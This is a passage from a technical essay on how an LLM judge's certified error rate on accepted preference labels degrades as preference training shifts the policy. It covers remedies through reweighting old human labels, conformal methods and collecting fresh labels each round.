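In the running example, a round has 10,000 pairs, the judge accepts 5,000 of them, and up to 500 of the accepted labels are wrong. Suppose the distribution of pairs shifts by a total variation distance of 0.1, so that the probability of any event can change by at most 10 percentage points. In the worst case, 1,000 pairs that the judge accepts and labels wrongly replace 1,000 that it would have accepted and labelled correctly. The judge still accepts 5,000 pairs, but 1,500 of the labels are now wrong, so the accepted error rate rises from 10% to 30%. If the 1,000 new errors had instead replaced pairs on which the judge abstained, the rate would be 1,500 out of 6,000, or 25%.

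In general, let $c$ be the acceptance rate in round one, $\alpha$ the certified error rate and $d$ the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of pairs. The share of all pairs that the judge accepts and gets wrong was at most $\alpha c$ and can rise by at most $d$. The share that it accepts and gets right can fall by at most $d$. If the first share started at $\alpha c$ and the second at $(1-\alpha)c$, then

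$$\text{accepted error rate} \le \frac{\alpha c + d}{(\alpha c + d) + \big((1-\alpha)c - d\big)} = \alpha + \frac{d}{c}$$

A lower starting error rate only lowers the result. Once $d$ reaches $(1-\alpha)c$, the bound is 100% and carries no information.

Because this is covariate shift, $d$ can be measured on the pairs alone. If people's preferences also changed, the distance would have to include the labels and could be larger.

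The inequality also holds if $c$ is replaced by the acceptance rate on the new pairs, which the developer can observe. SCOPE's loss $S(E-\alpha)$ lies between $-\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, a range of width 1, so its average rises by at most $d$. Dividing the average loss by the new acceptance rate gives the excess over $\alpha$.

Because $c$ is in the denominator, a judge that accepts few pairs is more exposed to shift. For Llama-3.1-70B, which accepted only 7.2% of MT-Bench pairs at a 5% target, a distance of 0.07 would make even a valid bound useless. A stricter target gives a lower error rate on the calibration distribution but usually leaves less protection once the policy changes.

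### Why feedback does not spoil the derivation

The derivation holds even if the policy depends on the calibration set. It starts from a high-probability guarantee like the one in *Trust or Escalate*, which holds for at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of calibration sets. For any one of those sets, the threshold is a fixed number, and the rest of the derivation only compares two distributions of pairs, so it doesn't matter how training produced the second one.

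If the threshold was good in round one, the inequality holds in every later round with that round's $d$, so the developer does not have to divide $\delta$ among the rounds. Because $d$ is always the distance from the first policy to the current one, several small updates can add up to a large $d$, although they can also partly cancel.

A guarantee that holds only on average over calibration sets supports a weaker statement, in which the distance in the inequality is also an average, taken over the policies that different calibration sets would have produced. A developer sees only one of those policies, so they cannot measure the average.

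### From total variation to KL divergence

Pinsker's inequality turns the KL divergence that training code logs into a limit on $d$: the total variation distance between any two distributions is at most $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$. If the KL divergence for a single answer, averaged over prompts, is $K$, then the divergence for a pair is $2K$, because the policy draws the two answers independently and the logarithms add. So $d \le \sqrt{K}$, and

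$$\text{accepted error rate} \le \alpha + \frac{\sqrt{K}}{c}$$

For a certified error rate of 10%, this gives the following limits:

| KL per answer (nats) | Judge accepts 25% | Judge accepts 50% | Judge accepts 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| 0.001 | 23% | 16% | 14% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 30% | 21% |
| 0.05 | 99% | 55% | 35% |
| 0.2 | no limit | 99% | 60% |

A policy that has moved by 0.01 nats has barely learnt anything. By Pinsker's inequality for single answers, the frequency of any feature of its answers, such as mentioning scattering or being correct, has risen by at most 7 percentage points. But if the judge accepts half of the pairs, the limit on its error rate has already tripled.

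In *best-of-$n$* sampling, a simple way to improve a policy, the policy writes $n$ answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$ for its KL divergence from ordinary sampling. With $n = 2$, the divergence is 0.19 nats, and Pinsker's inequality gives a limit of 98% for a judge that accepts half of the pairs. The inequality slightly overestimates the distance between the two distributions of pairs. The exact distance is 0.36, which gives a limit of 82%. So training a policy to write what used to be the better of its two attempts, as scored by the reward model, is enough to remove most of the guarantee.

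The limit on $d$ also depends on how the developer forms pairs. If the developer samples eight answers and pairs the best with the worst, the pair depends on all eight, so its KL divergence can be as large as $8K$. The limit on $d$ then doubles to $2\sqrt{K}$, and a judge that accepts half of the pairs reaches a limit of 100% when $K$ is about 0.05 nats instead of 0.2.

### How far preference training moves a policy

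Some papers report KL divergence per token and others per answer. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) gives the divergence for a whole answer as the expected sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over answers sampled from the new policy. A small divergence per token can therefore add up to a large one per answer.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that the divergence after a DPO run averaged 0.082 nats per token over eight repetitions, and describes this as mild drift. At that rate, the divergence over a 100-token answer is about 8 nats, roughly forty times the level at which the bound becomes useless for a judge that accepts half of the pairs. At the earliest checkpoint, the divergence was 0.022 nats per token, or about 2 nats for an answer of that length. The conversion is rough because the measurements used reference answers to an extraction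 task, not the policy's own answers.

Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further. Wolf and colleagues compare methods at divergences of 50 to 200 nats and beyond, with a very weak KL penalty ($\beta = 0.0001$). When they started each round from the previous round's policy, the divergence accumulated. Starting each round from the original model avoided this, but a single round still moved the policy far outside any range where the inequality is useful.

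The lowest published KL figures are harder to interpret because it is unclear whether they are per answer or per token. In a small comparison in *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026), DPO had the lowest KL of the methods tested, 0.079. If that figure is for a whole answer, the error rate could be as high as 66%. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), Rao, Yu and colleagues measured values between 0.003 and 0.007 for repeated rounds of DPO on mathematics. If those values are for whole solutions, the upper limit on the error rate is between 21% and 27%. If they are per token, a solution of 100 tokens has moved by 0.3 to 0.7 nats, and the bound no longer limits the error rate.

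Rao and colleagues also show why a policy cannot learn to solve difficult problems while staying close to where it started. Suppose training raises its success rate on a problem from 1 in 16 to 1 in 2. This change alone implies a divergence of at least 0.73 nats on that problem, whatever the training method. The average over all prompts can be lower, because the policy may hardly change on prompts it already handles well.

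Developers have some control over the distance. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with DPO and two related methods at seven values of $\beta$. The final divergence depended clearly on $\beta$, and in the runs they tracked it kept rising during a single pass through the data. A model with 1 billion parameters moved much further than one with 6.9 billion under the same settings.

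Gao and colleagues found that in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root grows in proportion to the steps. The limit on the error rate therefore rises steadily from the start. A run that followed this pattern and reached 50 nats after 6,000 steps would pass 0.01 nats at about step 85 and 0.2 nats at about step 380.

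### Measuring the distance directly

KL divergence can be large even when little of the distribution has moved. For example, a new policy might behave as before 95% of the time and otherwise write one particular answer that had probability $e^{-100}$ under the old policy, which is not unusual for a specific answer of a hundred tokens. The divergence is 4.8 nats, so Pinsker's inequality gives no useful limit. But only about 10% of pairs contain the new answer, so $d$ is about 0.1 and the accepted error rate is at most 30%.

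A developer who has kept the first policy can avoid this problem by estimating $d$ directly, without human labels:

$$d = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_0 \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_0 \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y_1 \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The average is over random pairs from the new policy. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so 1,000 pairs give a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. The usual estimate of KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the probability ratio over sampled answers, has no such limit on its error. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, note that this estimate varies a lot from sample to sample and can be negative, although the true divergence never is. They reduce the variance by computing the divergence exactly at each token.

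I would not expect the direct estimate to rescue the guarantee in ordinary training, though.

When training makes many small changes to token probabilities, the logarithm of the ratio for a whole answer is roughly normally distributed, so $d$ is about $2\Phi(\sqrt{K}) - 1$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For a judge that accepts half of the pairs, the limit reaches 100% at about 0.36 nats instead of 0.2. At 8 nats, $d$ is above 0.99.

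### A lapsed guarantee does not mean a worse judge

The worst case requires every change in the policy to turn a correct accepted label into a wrong one. A policy change of the same size could also turn wrong accepted labels into correct ones. If a judge accepts half of the pairs and its error rate starts at exactly 10%, a policy change of 0.01 nats could move that rate to anywhere from 0% to 30%.

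A more general result leads to the same conclusion. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, study methods that output a set of possible labels, which should contain the right one with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The *coverage gap* is the amount by which the actual probability falls short. With $n$ equally weighted calibration points, they prove that

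$$\text{coverage gap} \le \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{\text{TV}}(Z, Z^i)$$

Here $Z$ is the sequence of calibration points followed by the new point, and $Z^i$ is the same sequence with the new point and the $i$-th calibration point swapped. If the points are exchangeable, a swap does not change the sequence's distribution, so the gap is zero. If the points are independent, each term is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the two swapped points, so calibrating on the first policy gives a gap of at most about $2d$.

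The bound for judges has $d$ where Barber and colleagues' bound has $2d$, because all the calibration pairs come from one distribution, while their bound allows each point to have its own. The bound for judges also divides by $c$, because it covers only accepted labels. Feedback breaks the independence that the $2d$ version assumes. Their general theorem still holds, but its distances then involve the whole sequence and are hard to calculate.

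Barber and colleagues also let the developer fix weights in advance, for example to favour recent data, and *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) builds on this weighted version. The weights are useful when the calibration data come from several rounds, but they cannot help when every calibration pair comes from the first policy, because all the pairs are then equally out of date.

A sharper form of the theorem replaces the data with the scores computed from them, which can never increase the total variation distance, as Angelopoulos and colleagues note in their proof. For a judge, only three outcomes matter: an accepted correct label, an accepted wrong label and an abstention. If the policy learns to open every answer with "Great question!", $d$ may be close to 1, because the old policy almost never did so. But if the phrase affects neither people's preferences nor the judge's,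 the three outcomes stay as common as before and the error rate is still 10%.

Barber and colleagues stress that, without further assumptions, one cannot know in advance whether a shift will make a method too optimistic or too cautious. When Badshah and colleagues moved thresholds between benchmarks, some proved too optimistic and others too cautious. Different chatbots rarely write the same long answer, so $d$ was probably close to 1 when Jung and colleagues tested their cascade on unfamiliar chatbots, but the cascade still met its target. Preference training differs from both tests because it moves the policy towards answers that the judge favours.

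## Keeping the bound by reweighting old human labels

The limit $\alpha + d/c$ has to allow for the worst case because it uses only the size of the shift. A developer who has both the first policy and the current one also knows the shift's direction. Running each policy over an answer gives its exact probability under that policy. Dividing the current probability by the first gives the factor by which training has made the answer more or less likely.

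Reweighting counts each old human label in proportion to how much more or less likely its pair of answers has become under the new policy, so a pair that is now three times as likely counts three times. For 500 pairs, this takes one pass of the old and new policies over 1,000 answers and no new human work. If the policy drifts towards answers that the judge gets wrong, those errors count for more and the threshold becomes stricter, while drift towards easy comparisons can make it looser.

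### Weighted conformal prediction on five pairs

In Tibshirani and colleagues' method, *weighted conformal prediction*, the judge outputs a set of labels for each pair. Each label's score is 1 minus the judge's probability for it, and the set includes every label whose score is at or below a threshold. The threshold should be high enough that the set contains the human label with a chosen probability, here 60%. The table lists five calibration pairs by the score of their human label, followed by the new pair.

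| Score of the human label | Cumulative share, equal weights | Weight | Cumulative share, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% | 0.5 | 8% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 0.5 | 17% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 1 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 1 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 83% | 2 | 83% |
| New pair (unknown, set to infinity) | 100% | 1 | 100% |

Ordinary conformal prediction gives each of the six pairs a share of one sixth. Nobody knows the new pair's score yet, so the method cautiously places its share at infinity. The threshold is the lowest score at which the cumulative share reaches 60%, which is 0.4. The weighted version, as Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, write it, gives pair $i$ the share

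$$p_i = \frac{w_i}{w_1 + \dots + w_n + w_{n+1}}$$

where $w_i$ is the factor by which pair $i$ has become more likely. In the example, the current policy is twice as likely to write the pair that the judge got badly wrong, and the threshold rises to 0.8. If the judge gives the two labels of a new pair probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, their scores are 0.3 and 0.7. At a threshold of 0.4, only the first label qualifies. At 0.8 both do, which amounts to abstaining.

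The new pair also has a weight, which the developer can calculate before anyone labels the pair. If that weight were 5 instead of 1, the calibration pairs would hold only half of the total weight. The cumulative share would not reach 60% at any finite score, so the judge would have to abstain.

To see why these shares are correct, suppose we see the six pairs without knowing which is new. The first policy generated five of them and the current policy generated the sixth. The probability that pair $i$ is the new one is proportional to its probability under the current policy times the probabilities of the other five under the first policy. Dividing by the product of all six probabilities under the first policy leaves $w_i$. The guarantee is exact for any number of calibration pairs, but it holds on average over calibration sets. It requires exact weights and a policy that does not depend on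 the calibration set.

### The weight of an answer pair

Ackermann and colleagues derive the weight for pairs of answers. The probability of a labelled pair is the probability of the prompt, times the policy's probability for each answer, times the probability of the human label given the prompt and answers. Training changes only the policy's two factors, so the others cancel:

$$w(x, y_0, y_1) = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_0 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_0 \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_1 \mid x)}$$

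Suppose training has made the scattering answer 1.5 times as likely and the sea answer half as likely. A pair with one of each then has a weight of 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, a pair with two such scattering answers has a weight of 2.25, and a pair with two such sea answers has a weight of 0.25.

The ratio exists only if the old policy could have written every answer the new one writes. Ackermann and colleagues point out that language models meet this condition because they give every sequence of tokens some probability. However, many developers sample only from the most likely tokens at each step, which gives most sequences a probability of zero. The calibration answers therefore have to be sampled without this cut-off, and the probabilities in the formula have to reflect the temperature the developer used.

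Reweighting is easier for a judge than in the problem Taufiq and colleagues study, because the judge has both answers before it labels them. They predict the outcome of a decision, such as how relevant a recommendation will be to a user, before the new policy has made the decision. Their weights therefore depend on an estimated model of how decisions lead to outcomes, which the weights for a judge's error bound don't need.

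The formula assumes that the developer pairs answers at random. If the developer instead samples eight answers and pairs the best with the worst, the weight needs another factor, $(q_{\text{new}}/q_{\text{old}})^6$. Here $q$ is the probability that another answer sampled from the policy would score between the two chosen answers, and the exponent is 6 because the other six answers must all score between those two. The developer can estimate $q$ by sampling more answers to the same prompt and scoring them, again without human labels.

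### Reweighting the accepted error rate

A label set that contains the human label 90% of the time is not the same as an accepted error rate of 10%. The judge could output both labels for most pairs, which can never be wrong, and still be wrong on a large share of the pairs where it commits to one. The accepted error rate needs its own weighted version. With $S_i = 1$ if the judge accepts pair $i$ and $E_i = 1$ if its label is wrong, the estimate for the current policy is

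$$\hat R = \frac{\sum_i w_i S_i E_i}{\sum_i w_i S_i}$$

In the first section's example, the judge accepted 250 of the 500 calibration pairs at a threshold of 0.8 and was wrong on 20, or 8%. Suppose the 20 errors now have an average weight of 2 and the 230 correct labels an average weight of 0.9. The weighted error rate is then 40 out of 247, or 16%, so a developer with a 10% target has to raise the threshold.

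This is only an estimate, and the binomial bound from *Trust or Escalate* does not apply to pairs with unequal weights. If no weight can exceed $W$, a developer can keep each calibration pair with probability $w_i/W$ and discard the rest. The remaining pairs are an exact sample from the current policy, as if people had labelled its answers directly, so the bound applies to them.

Thinning shrinks the calibration set. On average, one pair in $W$ survives, so a limit of $W = 10$ reduces 500 pairs to about 50. If the judge accepts 25 of those and gets every one right, the upper bound on its error rate at 90% confidence is 8.8%. With one error, the bound rises to 14.7%, which is too high to meet a 10% target. A developer who wants 500 pairs left after thinning at this limit has to start with about 5,000.

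### When the policy has learnt from the calibration set

In the running example, the calibrated threshold determines which labels the policy learns from, so the current policy depends on the calibration set. The argument for the weights then fails, because it relies on comparing different guesses about which pair is new while holding the policy fixed. A different new pair would have changed the calibration set, and possibly the threshold and the policy.

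For example, suppose half of the first policy's answers are friendly but contain a factual slip, and the other half are plain. The judge overrates the friendly answers, and the developer calibrates the threshold on a single answer. If that answer is plain, the threshold is loose, and training moves the policy to 80% friendly answers. If it is friendly, the threshold is strict, and the policy stays at 50%.

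Now suppose we know that the calibration answer and the next answer are of different kinds, but not which came first. "Plain, then friendly" has a probability of $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.40$, and "friendly, then plain" has a probability of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The new answer is therefore the friendly one with probability $0.40/0.65$, or 62%. Ordinary weights use only the policy that the developer ended up with, so they wrongly put this probability at 80% if the calibration answer was plain and 50% if it was friendly.

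The calculation that gave 62% generalises. List every order in which the observed pairs could have arisen, work out the probability of each order, and add up the orders in which pair $i$ comes last:

$$p_i = \frac{\text{sum of } f(\text{order}) \text{ over the orders with pair } i \text{ last}}{\text{sum of } f(\text{order}) \text{ over all orders}}$$

Here $f$ is the joint probability density of all the pairs, the new one included, arriving in a given order. In *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, Prinster and colleagues prove that these *permutation weights* restore the conformal guarantee for any data with a joint density, no matter how each point depends on earlier ones.

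The exact weights are impractical to calculate. With 500 initial pairs and five later rounds of one pair each, the sum has about 32 trillion terms, even after treating the initial pairs as interchangeable. Many terms also require the policy that training would have produced from a different sequence of data. Prinster and colleagues therefore keep only the factors from the most recent $d$ rounds. They tested this on the design of fluorescent proteins, with 32 initial calibration points and a small neural network that is quick to retrain. Unweighted conformal prediction and a version that corrects for a single round both fell below the target coverage. Weights that covered the last three or four rounds maintained the target in all ten rounds, but some of the resulting intervals were infinitely wide, which for a judge is equivalent to abstaining.

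Preference training allows an easier repair, because the calibration set can influence the policy through a single number, the threshold. Suppose the developer fixes ten possible thresholds in advance and uses the calibration labels only to choose among them. For a given random seed, training can then produce only ten policies, and the policy for each threshold doesn't depend on the calibration set. The developer needs to train only the policy for the chosen threshold, and calculates its weighted bound with a failure probability of $\delta/10$ instead of $\delta$. The chance that the bound would fail for any of the ten policies is then at most $\delta$, so it doesn't matter how the developer chose among them.

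This correction requires surprisingly few extra labels. To certify an error rate of at most 10% with $\delta = 0.1$, a judge needs 22 correct labels in a row. With $\delta/10$ it needs 44. If the developer resets the threshold in each of four rounds using the same labels, there are 10,000 possible sequences of thresholds, so the judge needs 110 correct labels in a row at $\delta/10{,}000$. The correction works only for high-probability bounds, and it fails if the calibration labels also enter training in some other way.

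### A high-probability bound for policies that keep learning

Guo and colleagues developed a method for settings in which a policy alternates between learning and collecting labelled data. It builds on Conformal Policy Control, which keeps the risk below a target on average. They instead want the risk in each round to exceed the target $\alpha$ with probability at most $\delta$. The method chooses from a fixed list of candidates, which for a judge could be different thresholds. Each candidate has a loss between 0 and a known maximum $B$. The accepted error rate fits this format if one adds $\alpha$ to SCOPE's loss $S(E - \alpha)$. The sum lies between 0 and 1, and its average is at most $\alpha$ exactly when the accepted error rate meets the target.

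Guo and colleagues first approximate the permutation weights. Retraining the policy for every possible order of the data is infeasible, so they hold the sequence of trained policies fixed and permute only the data. They then build a table with a row for each policy and a column for each data point. Each cell holds the probability that the policy gives to that point. The *Sinkhorn algorithm* alternately rescales the rows and the columns, starting with the rows, until every row and column adds up to 1. The last row contains the weights for the current policy.

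The approximation is crude with two data points. In the example with friendly and plain answers, it gives 67% instead of the correct 62% if the calibration answer was plain. The approximation improves quickly with more data. On a breast cancer dataset with 70 observations, the estimated false-negative rate was 2.4% with exact weights for the fixed policies and 2.6% with the Sinkhorn weights. In a test with five rounds of ten observations, Guo and colleagues also computed exact weights by retraining the policies for different orders. The total variation distance between these weights and the Sinkhorn weights was only 0.0013.

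Next, the method estimates each candidate's risk as the weighted average of the observed losses, assigning the new point the maximum loss $B$. Any of these estimates could be too low by chance, so Guo and colleagues add a safety margin that covers all candidates at once. They multiply each data point's contribution to the error of the estimate by a random number from a standard normal distribution, add up the results for each candidate and record the largest total. They repeat this 2,000 times to estimate how large the worst underestimate is likely to be, and use the $1-\delta$ quantile of the recorded totals as the margin. A candidate passes if its estimated risk plus the margin is at most $\alpha$. If none passes, the method uses a fallback whose risk is assumed to be at most $\alpha$. This assumption is hard to meet for a medical policy, but a judge can easily meet it by abstaining on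 every pair.

The guarantee is asymptotic:

$$\limsup_{t \to \infty} P\big(\text{risk in round } t+1 > \alpha\big) \le \delta$$

The proof applies only as the amount of data goes to infinity, so it gives no figure for 500 pairs or any other finite number. It assumes that the policies converge, with their average squared distance from some reference policy shrinking to zero, but the policy is usually still moving during preference training. It also assumes that every policy gives every possible action at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon$. This is reasonable for a choice among six stocks, but an answer of a hundred tokens may have a probability of $e^{-100}$. For such answers, $\varepsilon$ would have to be so small that the limit is irrelevant to any real calibration set.

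The most relevant experiment uses SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and saved eleven versions during training. At each version, a separate classifier estimated whether the model's answer was correct, and the system answered only if this estimate passed a threshold. The target was an error rate among answered questions, or accepted error rate, of at most 10% with 80% confidence. They began calibration with 512 labelled answers from the first version, added 128 from each later one, and repeated the procedure 200 times.

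The method kept the error rate below 10% at every version and met the required 80% success rate. A comparison search that uses binomial bounds and ignores the shift also met the target when calibration began with 512 or 1,024 labels, because its bounds are very cautious. When calibration began with 4,096 labels, the search's error rate exceeded the target at later versions, while that of Guo and colleagues' method stayed below it. By the last version, about three-quarters of the search's data came from the first version, compared with less than a third when it began with 512 labels. A large stock of old labels can therefore cause the error rate to exceed the target if a developer does not reweight them.

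The bootstrap margin is also less conservative than a bound that holds for finite samples. When the required success rate was 60%, a margin based on a standard concentration inequality succeeded in nearly 100% of runs, which means it rejected many acceptable candidates. The bootstrap margin's success rate was closer to the requirement.

These results give only limited support for reweighting old labels. The model chose among a few fixed options, so its probability ratios stayed moderate. The calibration data did not influence the saved versions, so there was no feedback. Most importantly, every version supplied new labels. Guo and colleagues prove that if all the labelled data come from one policy, the permutation weights for a fixed sequence of policies reduce to ordinary weights. A developer whose labels all come from the first policy would therefore gain almost nothing from permutation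 weights.

### Clipping, matching and embeddings

Weights can go wrong because some are enormous or because the developer has to estimate them. One quantity measures the damage in both cases. Taufiq and colleagues show that replacing the true weights $w$ with estimates $\hat w$ lowers the coverage of a label set by at most

$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big|\hat w - w\big|$$

If the estimated weights average 1, $\Delta$ is the total variation distance between the reweighted old pairs and the current policy's pairs. It then replaces $d$ in the previous section's argument, so the accepted error rate is at most $\alpha + \Delta/c$. If every weight is 1, $\Delta$ equals $d$, so reweighting helps to the extent that it makes $\Delta$ smaller than $d$.

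Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, deal with enormous weights by capping them at a value $B$. A few pairs then cannot dominate the result, but the capped weights underrepresent the answers that have become much more likely. Wang and Goel call the missing weight the clipping bias:

$$\Delta_B = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[\max(0,\, w - B)\big]$$

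The true weights average 1, so the developer can estimate the bias by subtracting the average capped weight from 1. If the capped weights average 0.97, the bias is 0.03, and the developer has to aim for 93% coverage to get label sets that contain the human label 90% of the time. The developer adds $\Delta_B/c$ for the accepted error rate. Unlike most guarantees in weighted conformal prediction, Wang and Goel's holds with high probability over the calibration set. The number of labels it requires grows with $B^2$.

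Capping the weights on the old labels also makes the thinning procedure practical for language models, where these weights otherwise have no useful upper limit. The table shows the effect of a cap of 10, assuming, as before, that the logarithm of the probability ratio is roughly normally distributed.

| KL per answer (nats) | Distance $d$ without weights | Clipping bias with a cap of 10 | Added to the error limit if the judge accepts half |
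|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.004 | 1 point |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 4 points |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 16 points |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 57 points |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.60 | no limit |

Without weights, a move of only 0.01 nats adds 16 points. With weights, the policy can move about fifty times as far for the same loss of protection. This is the best argument for reweighting, but the method discards about nine-tenths of the calibration pairs. A cap of 100 would reduce the bias at 1 nat from 0.28 to 0.05, but thinning would then leave about 5 pairs out of 500. The DPO run discussed in the previous section moved the policy by roughly 8 nats for a 100-token answer. At that distance, a cap of 10 leaves a bias of 0.99, so the weighted bound is as uninformative as the unweighted one.

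Wang and Goel tested clipping on photographs from wildlife cameras, where the calibration and test images came from different locations and a model had to learn the weights. The target coverage was 80%. Unweighted conformal prediction averaged well below that. Ordinary and clipped weights both averaged close to 80%, but coverage varied less over 30 trials with clipped weights. Looser caps of 40 and 80 led to significant undercoverage, even though a looser cap has less bias.

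A developer who knows both policies can skip the weight estimation in that experiment. Estimation is necessary when the labelled answers came from a model whose probabilities are unavailable, or when the prompts change, since the policies' probabilities don't reflect changes in what users ask. The usual approach is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the two groups are equally large and the classifier gives an input a 0.75 probability of being new, the input's estimated weight is $0.75/0.25 = 3$.

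Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* that such classifiers cannot estimate ratios reliably on raw text because the space of possible prompts is too large. They first convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents its meaning, and train the classifier on those. A new prompt's estimated weight can still be far larger than all the others, and its label set would then contain every label. They therefore replace the new prompt's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from many subjects, their method gave more reliable coverage than unweighted conformal prediction when the subject changed.

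Weights estimated from embeddings reflect changes in prompts better than changes in answers. An answer that says the sky reflects the sea and one that says air scatters blue light may have similar embeddings, since both briefly explain the colour of the sky. If the policy shifts from one to the other, the weights will hardly change, although the judge's errors may.

*Kernel mean matching* avoids estimating ratios. It searches directly for weights between 0 and a cap that make the old inputs, taken together, resemble the new ones on a large family of smooth features. Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, bound the resulting error in coverage by a term for the remaining mismatch plus

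$$\Big(5 + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\log\tfrac{1}{\delta}}\Big)\Big/\sqrt{\text{ESS}}$$

where ESS is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would be as informative. Even with a perfect match and an effective sample size of 500, this allows an error of 27 percentage points at $\delta = 0.1$. The bound explains what good weights have to achieve, but it is far too loose to certify a judge. In practice the method did better than that. On tests of molecular properties, it reduced the gap between actual and target coverage by more than half relative to existing methods.

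Laghuvarapu and colleagues also propose a selective version that suits judges. It sets aside new inputs that have no close counterparts among the old ones and matches only the rest. A judge could likewise abstain on answers that the first policy would hardly ever have written, even if its confidence is high. The guarantee then covers only the inputs that remain. As the policy moves away from its starting point, the judge will abstain on more inputs, excluding first the answers that training has newly taught the policy.

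### Retraining the judge with the same weights

Ackermann and colleagues use the pair weights to improve a reward model rather than to certify it. A small reward model cannot match human preferences everywhere, so it fits best where it has the most training data, on answers from the first policy. If each labelled pair counts in proportion to how likely the current policy is to write it, the reward model should be most accurate on the answers it now has to score.

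Training runs in stages of 100,000 samples. The first stage is ordinary RLHF. The developer then calculates the weight of every labelled pair under the current policy, trains a new reward model on the weighted pairs and keeps training the policy against it. From then on, the KL penalty ties the policy to its version at the start of the stage, not to the original model. As the number of labelled pairs grows, the weighted reward model approaches the best one available for the current policy's answers. With a limited number of pairs, the error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight.

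The experiments tested this on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chatbot answers. An 8-billion-parameter reward model was the gold judge. It labeled the original pairs and compared the final policy's answers with reference answers. The table gives the policy's win rates.

| Task and model | Standard RLHF | Three stages with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
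| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains are large for summaries and about three points for chat. Only the first row is an average over several random seeds. With GPT-4.1 nano in place of the gold reward model, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

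It is less clear that the weights caused these gains. Exact weights varied too much, so Ackermann and colleagues flattened them with the power $\eta = 0.001$. A pair that has become 22,000 times as likely then counts only 1% more than a pair whose probability has not changed. Powers up to 0.03 also beat standard RLHF, with no clear trend. In a separate comparison with one seed, standard RLHF reached 59.6%. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty, without retraining the reward model, raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Most of the two-stage improvement may therefore come from the looser penalty. No run in the comparison retrained the reward model with equal weights, which would have isolated the effect of the weighting.

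Flattening the weights is acceptable for training, where only the policy's improvement matters, but not for an error bound. With $\eta = 0.001$, the weighted calibration set is almost the same as the unweighted one, so the certified error rate would still be the rate on the first policy's answers.

Ackermann and colleagues' method also doesn't bound how often the reward model disagrees with people. Their theorem compares the weighted reward model with the best one of the same kind, which may itself often disagree with people, and the win rates measure the policy's answers, not the judge's errors. To certify the retrained reward model, the developer needs human-labelled pairs that the retraining did not use, and needs to weight them without the flattening.

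## Keeping the bound by collecting new human labels

Old human labels become less useful as training proceeds because the current policy rarely writes the answers they describe. The direct remedy is to have people label the current policy's answers. The newly labelled pairs then come from the same distribution as the pairs the judge will label, so the guarantee from round one holds again. The developer doesn't have to reweight old labels or limit how far training moves the policy. If the judge's error rate is the same, checking it on a policy that has moved 50 nats from its starting point takes no more labels than checking it on one that has moved 0.01 nats. New labels also reflect changes in prompts and human preferences, which can't be detected from the policies' probabilities.

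Keeping the bound this way takes human work in every round. The amount depends on how many labels each check needs and how often the policy changes.

### One round with a check in it

The plain schedule has six steps:

1. Freeze the policy.
2. Sample answer pairs from it, with the prompts and pairing rule that training will use, and set some aside at random.
3. Have people label the pairs set aside.
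4. Reset the judge's threshold using those labels.
5. Let the judge label the remaining pairs, and drop those on which it abstains.
6. Train the policy on the accepted labels, then return to step 1.

Feedback between rounds does not invalidate the bound. Earlier calibration sets helped shape the current policy, but once the developer freezes that policy, it is a fixed distribution, and both groups of pairs are independent draws from it. The new calibration set can influence only the next policy, which gets its own labels. The developer can also add the human labels to the training data in step 6, because the guarantee concerns the judge's labels on the other pairs.

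The guarantee covers only pairs that the frozen policy wrote. Those are all the pairs in a large round of online DPO, but in PPO a check at the start of a round provides little information about the answers written a thousand steps later. A developer could pause more often, for instance after every tenth update, an interval at which Lanchantin and colleagues found almost no loss in performance, but a run of 1,000 updates would then have 100 rounds to check.

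### How many labels ten rounds take

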